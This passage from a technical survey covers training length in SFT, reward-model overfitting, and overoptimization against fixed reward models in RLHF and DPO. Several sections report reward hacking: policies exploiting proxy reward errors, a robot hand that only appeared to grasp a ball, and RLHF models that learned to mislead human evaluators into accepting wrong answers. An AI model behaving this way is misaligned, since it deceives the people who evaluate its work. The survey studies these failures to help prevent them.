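| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 (100) | 34.4 (100) | 18.7 (100) |
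| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

For all three models, eight passes over 6,400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by a wide margin. With more epochs, Olmo3-7B levels off, Qwen3-8B declines slowly after peaking at 16 epochs, and Qwen3-4B loses more than half of its best score by 128 epochs. Repetition may not be the cause of these declines, because in this design more epochs also mean fewer different examples. The researchers list a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

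A second experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues is closer to the choice most developers face, which is whether to train on their existing dataset again or pay for more data. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems and trained Olmo3-7B on them. Four epochs on 1,600 solutions gave an average score of 22.1. Sixteen epochs on the same solutions raised it to 35.5, while four epochs on 6,400 solutions gave only 24.1, although both of the longer runs made 25,600 updates.

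New examples did help once there was enough repetition. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 solutions raised the score from 26.1 to 35.5. When the solutions came from a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in data made almost no difference (20.6 against 20.8), but repetition still helped.

Much of the gain seems to come from a simple cause: the models that repeated their data finished their answers. The researchers cut off every answer at 30,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer normally contains no solution to mark. On GPQA they counted the outcomes of 792 attempts by Olmo3-7B:

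| Epochs | Finished answers | Correct answers | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

The share of correct answers among the finished ones barely changes. The model may still have reasoned better after 16 epochs. If it finished mainly the easier questions after one epoch, then 40.6% on nearly all the questions would be an improvement. But the jump from 17 to 38 points probably does not mean that its reasoning ability doubled.

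Researchers have not yet explained why repetition teaches a model to finish its answers. Every run in the main comparison made 51,200 updates on complete answers, so every model saw an ending 51,200 times. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps a model learn the convention of ending a long chain of reasoning, but they leave the mechanism as an open problem. Like Zhou and colleagues, they favour the view that SFT brings out abilities the model already has. This view fits well with their finding that Olmo3-7B learned about as much from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 when trained on the wrong solutions and 37.3 when trained on the correct ones. On AIME 2025, the scores were 33.3 and 34.2. Another possible reason they give for this result is that the wrong solutions came from harder problems.

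Choosing the stopping point by held-out loss would have ended training too early, as with InstructGPT and LIMA. For Olmo3-7B, loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially with the number of epochs while benchmark scores improved. The model's predictions on those examples also became more confident, as in the ten-token example above.

Kopiczko and colleagues propose training token accuracy as the stopping signal instead. A developer would add epochs until the model predicts nearly every token of its training answers correctly. This signal is unusual because it measures how well the model has memorized its training data, but it takes little compute and needs no held-out answers. However, the main table shows that waiting for 100% would have taken both Qwen models past their best point. Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1% and had lost 3.4 points by the time it reached 99.9%, while Qwen3-8B did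 best at 97.7%. A threshold a few points below 100% fits these three models better.

Repeating examples did not make the models lose more general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects, Olmo3-7B's score fell somewhat in every kind of run, but it fell less after many epochs on 200 examples than after one epoch with the same number of updates on new examples.

These results may not carry over to ordinary chat data. InstructGPT's human-written answers averaged fewer than 100 tokens, so learning when to end an answer is a much smaller part of the task. Kopiczko and colleagues also did not ask people which answers they preferred. But as in the two earlier studies, held-out loss failed as a guide to how long to train, even though the data and model sizes were very different.

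### Why reward models usually get one epoch

Held-out loss measures how well a reward model predicts people's preferences, which is what developers want it to do. So when a second epoch raises that loss, as it did for InstructGPT, the reward model has become worse at predicting preferences.

InstructGPT's reward model overfit within a single epoch when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Each answer appeared in up to eight comparisons, and those comparisons led to separate updates. They then put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update. The model now processed each answer once per epoch instead of once per comparison, which took much less computation, and its held-out accuracy and loss improved greatly. For reward models, the number of updates that include an answer is therefore a better measure of repetition than the number of epochs.

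A likely reason for the difference from SFT is the amount of information in each example. A written answer gives the model a target at every token, with thousands in a long chain of thought, while a comparison gives it a single bit that is often unreliable. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so many of the recorded preferences would have gone the other way with a different labeler. A model that trains on them repeatedly can lower its loss further only by learning preferences that depend on who happened to label the example. The Tülu 3 trial, in which three epochs of DPO did worse than one, fits this explanation.

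In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) directly compared repeating data with adding new data. Their paper is mainly about training a policy too long against a fixed reward model. To study this, they had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 comparisons in place of human labelers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance, whatever their size.

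One possible explanation was that a small dataset allows too few updates. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained for four epochs instead of one, but the gold score did not change. A single epoch on four times as much data, which makes the same number of updates, did substantially better. With the mathematics solutions, by contrast, repeating the data four times as often helped much more than having four times as much of it.

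Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. If that holds, held-out loss is a sensible signal for when to stop training a reward model, even though it has worked poorly for SFT.

Their four epochs didn't help but apparently did no harm, whereas InstructGPT's second epoch was harmful. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, offer an account of overfitting that may explain the difference. They reduce the problem to three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. In the dataset, people have compared the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once.

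For the pair with 1,000 comparisons, the first answer wins about 731 times and loses about 269. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is about 1, which is correct, so further training does not push it away from that value. For the pair compared only once, if the first answer won, the loss is −log σ(gap), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A wider gap always lowers this loss, so with enough training the gap grows without limit.

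There is also a 27% chance that the single comparison goes the wrong way. Full training then gives the third answer an enormous score, and a policy that follows the reward model produces an answer whose true reward is 0. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons and any chosen margin, there is a three-answer problem in which the fully trained reward model has at least a 9% chance of doing worse than the true rewards by that margin. The problem disappears with a fixed pattern of comparisons and unlimited data.

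Stopping early limits the damage. In this example, suppose all three scores start at 0 and the program makes one update per comparison, with a learning rate of 0.01. After one epoch, the first answer's score is about 0.5 and the second's is about −0.5, which is close to the right gap. The third answer has been in only one comparison, which moved its score by less than 0.01, so the first answer ranks highest whichever way that comparison went. If it went the wrong way, the third answer overtakes the first after about 60 epochs. Large networks can fit individual comparisons far sooner, but they probably also learn what many comparisons agree on before they learn the chance results of single ones.

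Real preference data consists largely of rare comparisons, because people seldom judge the same pair of answers twice. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one. No comparison could be mislabeled, which may be why training on them for four epochs did no harm.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a method that allows more epochs. After each pass, it shifts the recorded labels towards the model's own predictions. These predictions are already close to the true preferences for pairs that have been compared many times. For rarely compared pairs, they are still close to even odds, so a single recorded result has less influence. They report better reward models with this method, both in simulations with a few answers and with neural networks.

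The speed of overfitting varies, and training for one epoch is not a fixed rule. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on individual comparisons over several epochs of reward-model training, on WebGPT and two other datasets. They defined confidence as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. Memorization should have raised confidence on nearly all comparisons, but on most it stayed close to zero and hardly changed.

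The exceptions were mostly pairs that length alone could decide. When the models were confident and right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and when they were confident and wrong, it was usually the shorter one. In these runs, more epochs did not move the models beyond length, the easiest pattern in the data. Changing the data had more effect. When Singhal and colleagues added pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different question, the correlation between score and length on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%.

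## Experiments on training too long against a fixed reward model

To find out how many RL steps a fixed reward model can support, researchers have to train past the best point and measure the true quality of the answers along the way. Each measurement would need a new set of human ratings, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a gold reward model in place of human raters.

### A gold model in place of human raters

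The best known of these experiments is by Gao and colleagues. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and held back 10% of its 100,000 labels for validation. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model.

The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had gone through two epochs of SFT. They trained it with PPO and used a KL penalty in only one set of runs. In the others, only PPO's clipping restrained the policy. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

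They also tested best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, as Meta's rejection sampling does, but leaves the policy unchanged. A larger n means more optimization. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the policy's ordinary answers is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about tornadoes and debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The more answers there are, the greater the chance that the proxy will badly overrate one of them.

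Gold scores fluctuated for individual prompts, but their average over many prompts rose smoothly to a peak and then fell, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

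$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). A high α means fast early gains, and a high β means that the proxy's errors eat into those gains sooner. The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

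If α = 1 and β = 0.3 (illustrative values, not the paper's), d* is about 10.3, so the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 106 nats, with a gain of about 3.1.

Turning this into a training length requires knowing how fast d grows. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that is k times as long as the best one therefore ends at d = kd*. Putting this into the formula gives

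$$\frac{R(kd^*)}{R(d^*)} = k\,(1 - \log k)$$

The constants α and β cancel, so the share of the gain that remains depends only on k. The KL values in the table still depend on the illustrative constants.

| Steps, as a multiple of the best number | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 68 | 98% |
| 1 | 106 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 153 | 98% |
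| 1.5 | 239 | 89% |
| 2 | 425 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 786 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues do not give these percentages, which are inferred from the fitted curve and the growth of KL. If they hold, a run that is 20% too short or too long loses almost none of the gain. Larger errors do more harm when the run is too long. Training for half the best number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice the best number loses 39%. At about 2.7 times the best number, the policy is no better than it was before reinforcement learning. A developer who is unsure of the right length by a factor of two should therefore prefer the shorter run, which also uses less compute.

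The best number of steps is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from 106 to about 403 nats, and the best run would be nearly twice as long, with a gain about 60% larger. Also, 106 nats is not a safe limit for other projects. In the summarization runs by Huang and colleagues, two of the policies trained against the smallest reward models had already failed badly at about 50 and 85 nats.

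The formula for reinforcement learning has less support than the one for best-of-n sampling, where the gold score followed d(α − βd). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the full curves, then fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked how well it predicted the rest, which is a weaker test. This formula also fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold score. If the learning rate falls during a run, later steps move the policy less, so d no longer grows in proportion to the number of steps.

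### Better reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before progress ended. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. Early progress was therefore much the same with small and large proxies, but it ended sooner with small ones. A developer who looked only at the first part of a run could easily miss the difference.

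Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly than making the proxy larger did. The researchers tested this in reinforcement learning with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

Policy size mattered less than they expected. They compared their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, so it should need more steps to reach its peak. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is a weak basis for deciding how long to train a much larger policy.

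KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so 10 nats is a lot of optimization for best-of-n but little for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A policy can also change in ways that raise KL without affecting either score, or change its behaviour a lot within a small KL budget. Gao and colleagues explained on the forum LessWrong that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

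### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Many developers rely on the KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues tested it in a separate set of runs with different penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it. With a strong enough penalty, the KL divergence and the gold score levelled off together during training. The researchers concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping.

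A simple calculation shows why it can. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1 for every unit of d, which roughly matches the straight-line growth that Gao and colleagues saw in the later part of their runs. With a penalty coefficient λ, the policy maximizes d − λd², which is highest at d = 1/(2λ). Once the policy gets there, further steps change little. With the illustrative α and β from above, the results are:

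| Penalty coefficient | KL where the policy settles (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 625 | 28% |

If this account is right, a developer who uses a penalty still has to choose a stopping point, but does so by setting the coefficient instead of the number of steps. The proxy score doesn't indicate the right coefficient. A weak penalty also gives developers false confidence, because a long enough run will still settle well past the peak.

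Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they report seeing some evidence of this. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of KL, and it appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they do not know why. The experiment is a reason to measure quality during a run with a penalty, but it does not prove that penalties never improve the best result a policy can reach.

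### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and tested whether several reward models resist overoptimization better than one. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the main proxies 44 million. They randomly reversed 25% of the labels in the comparisons used to train the proxies, to imitate disagreement between people. The gold score again rose and then fell.

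Each ensemble consisted of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the scores in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth, because of some quirk, gives it 6. The average is 2, so a policy trained on the average still gets extra reward by exploiting the fifth model. A policy trained on the lowest score, which is 1, gets no extra reward. The variance is 4, so subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the average to penalize disagreement gives a combined score of 0.

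Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was clearly lower.

That fits the idea that the penalty acts as early stopping, since a coefficient of 0.2 may have stopped the policy well before its peak. For single reward models trained on the noisy labels, a coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final gold score. Those policies passed their peak but still ended up better than policies held back by a strong penalty, so preventing all overoptimization did not produce the best model. But if a penalty only stopped a run early, some value between 0.01 and 0.2 should have settled near the peak and beaten both. Coste and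 colleagues may not have tried the right value, or penalties may have other effects.

Their runs lasted 3,000 PPO steps, which is about 768,000 answers if each step used a new batch of 256, but only about 24,000 if the researchers counted every update as a step. They doubled the number of steps for their largest proxy reward models (1.3 billion parameters) because the policy improved more slowly, which also suggests that the same step count does not work for every reward model.

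KL values aren't always comparable between papers. Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the square of the log probability ratio, which has less random variation than the usual estimate, the log ratio itself. The two agree on average for small changes. But if the estimate applies to whole answers, an answer that has become 22,000 times as likely counts as 50 nats instead of 10.

An ensemble can only remove errors that its members do not share. All five models here started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, and the artificial label errors were random. An ensemble would probably miss a bias that the human raters share, as would Anthropic's test with split preference data. The reward models also stayed fixed throughout each run, unlike in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

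### Limiting the reward instead of the distance

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that limits how high the policy can push the proxy score, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The method is designed for rewards that combine several simpler models, each of which measures one aspect of quality. Each component reward stops being useful beyond some score, and the researchers found that this point depends strongly on how the components correlate with each other. Tuning each reward separately could therefore give the wrong limits for the combination.

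Their method treats the limits as constraints and automatically adjusts the weight of each component reward during training to keep its score within the useful range. Once a component reaches its limit, training no longer pushes the policy to raise that score, so the exact number of steps should matter less.

The difficulty is finding the limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. The researchers first ran PPO without a KL penalty and plotted the gold score to see where the proxy stopped being useful. They then trained a policy to reach that proxy score while moving as little as possible from the starting model. This requires deliberately training too long once, with a trustworthy measure of quality throughout, and a developer who has both could also keep the best checkpoint from that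 run. The limit may be more useful if it carries over to later runs with the same reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a way to search for the limits during a single run. This avoids the extra run but still needs a measure of quality.

### DPO can peak within its first epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality rises and then falls in DPO much as it does in PPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven settings for how tightly training held the policy to its starting point. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset.

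The setting in question is DPO's own β, which appears in its loss for each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{preferred}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The two terms inside the brackets act as reward-model scores, and a 73% preference requires a difference of 1 between them. A smaller β makes the policy move further to fit the same comparison. With β at 0.1, the policy must change the log probabilities of the two answers by 10 nats relative to each other, and with β at 0.01, by 100 nats.

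With the loosest settings, the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best quality after a quarter of the first epoch, then got worse as KL kept growing. With a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so the models declined during most of their training after warm-up. The researchers tested only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later.

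In Tülu 3, three epochs of DPO did worse than one. Here, even one epoch can be too long if β is small, and saving only the final checkpoint would miss the best model. The DPO training loss and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly would not have helped much in finding it, because neither had much relation to the quality of the model's summaries at a given model size.

Two related methods, SLiC and IPO, use the same pairs with different losses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. SLiC's loss reaches zero once the gap is wide enough, and IPO's loss rises again if the gap grows too wide. SLiC behaved much like DPO, but IPO kept KL lower and overoptimized less. IPO showed little or no decline with the largest model.

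The smallest models declined almost immediately, and larger ones resisted the decline better. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit from a larger policy, but in DPO a single network is both the policy and the reward model, so the benefit may come from the better reward model.

The researchers also tried a correction that discourages long answers. It changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent the decline, so the models also exploited flaws unrelated to length. They saw similar patterns with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's preference data.

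The results are less precise than the plots suggest, because each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A small drop between two checkpoints could be chance. The stronger evidence is that the same rise and fall appears across methods and settings. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

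Policies in these experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models developers now train. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes harm to true quality at high KL as inevitable for both PPO and DPO-like methods when the proxy is imperfect. The IPO result is compatible with this because those models stayed at lower KL. It remains unclear whether a particular run will reach a KL high enough for the harm to appear.

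### What a gold model cannot show about people

An experiment with a gold model measures how well one reward model approximates another. If the gold model is wrong about what people want, the experiment still treats its scores as correct.

The sponge riddle is a small example. Out of 30,000 answers, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" in the road. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the experiment counted choosing the pothole as an improvement, although most people would probably prefer the sponge.

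Proxy and gold models may also share errors. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family for both, and they point out that reward models can correlate strongly with each other. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score will keep rising as the policy learns to produce it, so real overoptimization could begin earlier than the experiment suggests.

The gold score becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point. The gold model learned from human comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, and heavily optimized policies produce text unlike those answers. The gold model has an advantage over the proxy because the policies weren't optimized against it, but it may still be inaccurate on such text. The curves are probably most trustworthy near their start and least trustworthy at high KL, where they show the damage from over-optimization.

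Even if a reward model predicted human ratings perfectly, those ratings would still differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, which was enough to win the raters' approval. A gold model trained on such ratings would also score this behavior highly, so no experiment that used it could reveal the problem. The researchers also doubt that their policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in applying their formulas to models that are.

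### When people judge the answers

Human ratings can test whether the fall in quality is real or a product of the gold model. Stiennon and colleagues had already collected some in 2020. They trained summarization policies against one of their earlier reward models with a range of KL penalty coefficients, then had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written.

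With light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better than before, as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, their preference fell increasingly short of the prediction. At the heaviest optimization, a higher predicted preference went with a lower real one. The most heavily optimized policy with published samples had reached 250 nats. These results are the clearest evidence that the curves from gold models reflect something real about people's judgements.

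Stiennon and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, so their curve shows quality against KL and does not follow one policy through training. The curve is therefore not direct evidence about the number of steps. A single long run should trace a similar curve if a penalty acts like early stopping, but that assumption rests on a result that Gao and colleagues call sensitive to the training settings.

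Stiennon and colleagues also compared reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They optimized each with best-of-n sampling. Summary quality, as judged by people, peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with a reward model, which supports the finding that a better proxy allows more optimization. ROUGE also became less informative as the models changed. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from models trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labelers on about 62% of comparisons between summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

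People could see the decline in these summaries because a summary is short and easy to check against the post. Their judgement is less reliable on harder tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes 150 hours of human evaluations of answers to reading-comprehension questions (from the QuALITY dataset) and programming problems (from APPS). The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could measure how often the evaluators were wrong.

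RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators without making them better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct, rose by 24% on the reading questions and by 18% on the programming problems. This misleading behaviour arose even though the researchers used widely accepted reward signals and had not designed them to be easy to exploit.

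A developer who chose a checkpoint by human approval could therefore keep training while approval rose and correctness did not. A gold model trained on the same approval judgments would not show a peak either. Where correct answers are available, comparing them with the raters' decisions can reveal the gap between approval and correctness. The study compares models only before and after RLHF, so it does not show how early in training the gap opened or whether a shorter run would have avoided it.

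## Theory of where optimizing a reward model stops paying

In the experiments with a fixed reward model, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. Random errors in the reward model are not enough to explain the fall. In the simplest mathematical model of a flawed reward, a policy that optimizes harder keeps improving, but more slowly than its proxy score does.

### Independent errors slow progress without reversing it

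Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true reward X plus an error Z. The two are independent, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves). Gao and colleagues give the average true reward of answers whose proxy score is c:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in proxy scores due to real differences in quality. If the errors have the same variance as the true rewards, the fraction is 1/2, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. If the errors have three times the variance of the true rewards, it brings a quarter of a point. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a better answer on average.

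For example, let both variances be 1 and use best-of-n sampling. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 has a true reward about 1.1 points above average. Out of 100 answers it is 1.8 points above, and out of 1,000 it is 2.3. With a perfect reward model, the gains would be 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 points. The errors reduce the gain by about 30% at every n, but more optimization never lowers the true reward, so the only reason to stop is the cost of computing.

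Errors like these may explain why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score from early in a run, which is how Gao and colleagues interpret their constant α. These errors alone would not make the gold score fall. They expect a fall to come mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose that quality rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then falls at the same rate, and that every answer in the training data is shorter than 300 words. The reward model correctly learns from these answers that longer is better, so it gives a 500-word answer 5 points, although its true quality is only 1.

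Gao and colleagues attribute most of β, the constant that bends the gold curve downwards, to this cause. That would fit their finding that β is smaller for larger reward models, if larger models learn patterns that hold further from the training data. They did not test this explanation separately.

The effect of optimization also depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares several patterns of error by plotting win rate against KL divergence. When the reward model is wrong about the answers it scores highest, the win rate can look acceptable at low KL and then collapse as KL grows. When it ranks the top 10% or so correctly, the win rate comes close to the best possible at moderate KL, even if it ranks all the other answers wrongly. Optimization at first mostly moves probability away from poor answers, then concentrates it on the few with the highest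 scores as KL grows.

### When a KL penalty fails

A reward model could also make rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

Their proof constructs a policy that answers as before almost all the time. In a small share of cases, 10/t in this example, it gives an answer that the proxy overrates by more than t points. This raises the average proxy score by about 10 points or more, whatever the value of t. The cost in KL is approximately

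$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{\Pr(\text{error} > t)}$$

The table gives this cost for two illustrative error distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the probability of an error above t is 1/t³.

| Size of the error, t | Share of answers that exploit it | KL with heavy-tailed errors (nats) | KL with normal errors (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

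With normal errors, larger errors are so rare that each further gain from exploiting them incurs a larger penalty, whereas with heavy-tailed errors the penalty for each further gain shrinks. In the last row, the policy gives its usual answers 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true quality hardly changes. With InstructGPT's penalty coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.000006 points of reward, for a gain of at least 10. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

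The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing. A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure, because no single answer can then score highly enough to make up for its rarity.

They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, a policy trained to its optimum can reach any level of true reward if the KL penalty is weak enough. This extends the simple model above to many other distributions.

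To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling also score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

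Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points but add 13 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

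If these reward models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline happens because the reward model's errors depend on quality, but they say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

One of their examples shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but for mediocre answers, with true rewards between −1 and 1, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet answers with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, while those with a score of at least 4 average only 0.32. In the group scoring at least 4, overrated mediocre answers are more than 500 times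 as common as answers whose true reward is at least 4.

Kwa and colleagues write that the average eventually returns to 0 as the required proxy score rises, but direct calculation suggests that it slowly approaches 1. Either way it stays bounded, whereas with independent errors of the same size it would rise without limit. Unbiased errors without heavy tails can therefore still produce a peak and a decline.

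For heavy tails, the remedy may be a different measure of distance. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, the penalty uses Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. Whereas KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, the Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratios first and then takes the logarithm:

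$$D_2 = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right]$$

In the last row of the table, the exploiting answers have become 10 trillion times as likely and make up 0.001% of all answers. The average ratio is therefore about 100 million. The policy's Rényi divergence is the logarithm of that average, about 18 nats, while its KL divergence is 0.0003 nats.

Zhang and colleagues prove that capping Rényi divergence limits the reward a policy can gain for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, though these tails are lighter than the one in the table. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial attacks on the reward, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. Rényi penalties may not help with errors that depend on quality.

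### How far the preference data can take a policy

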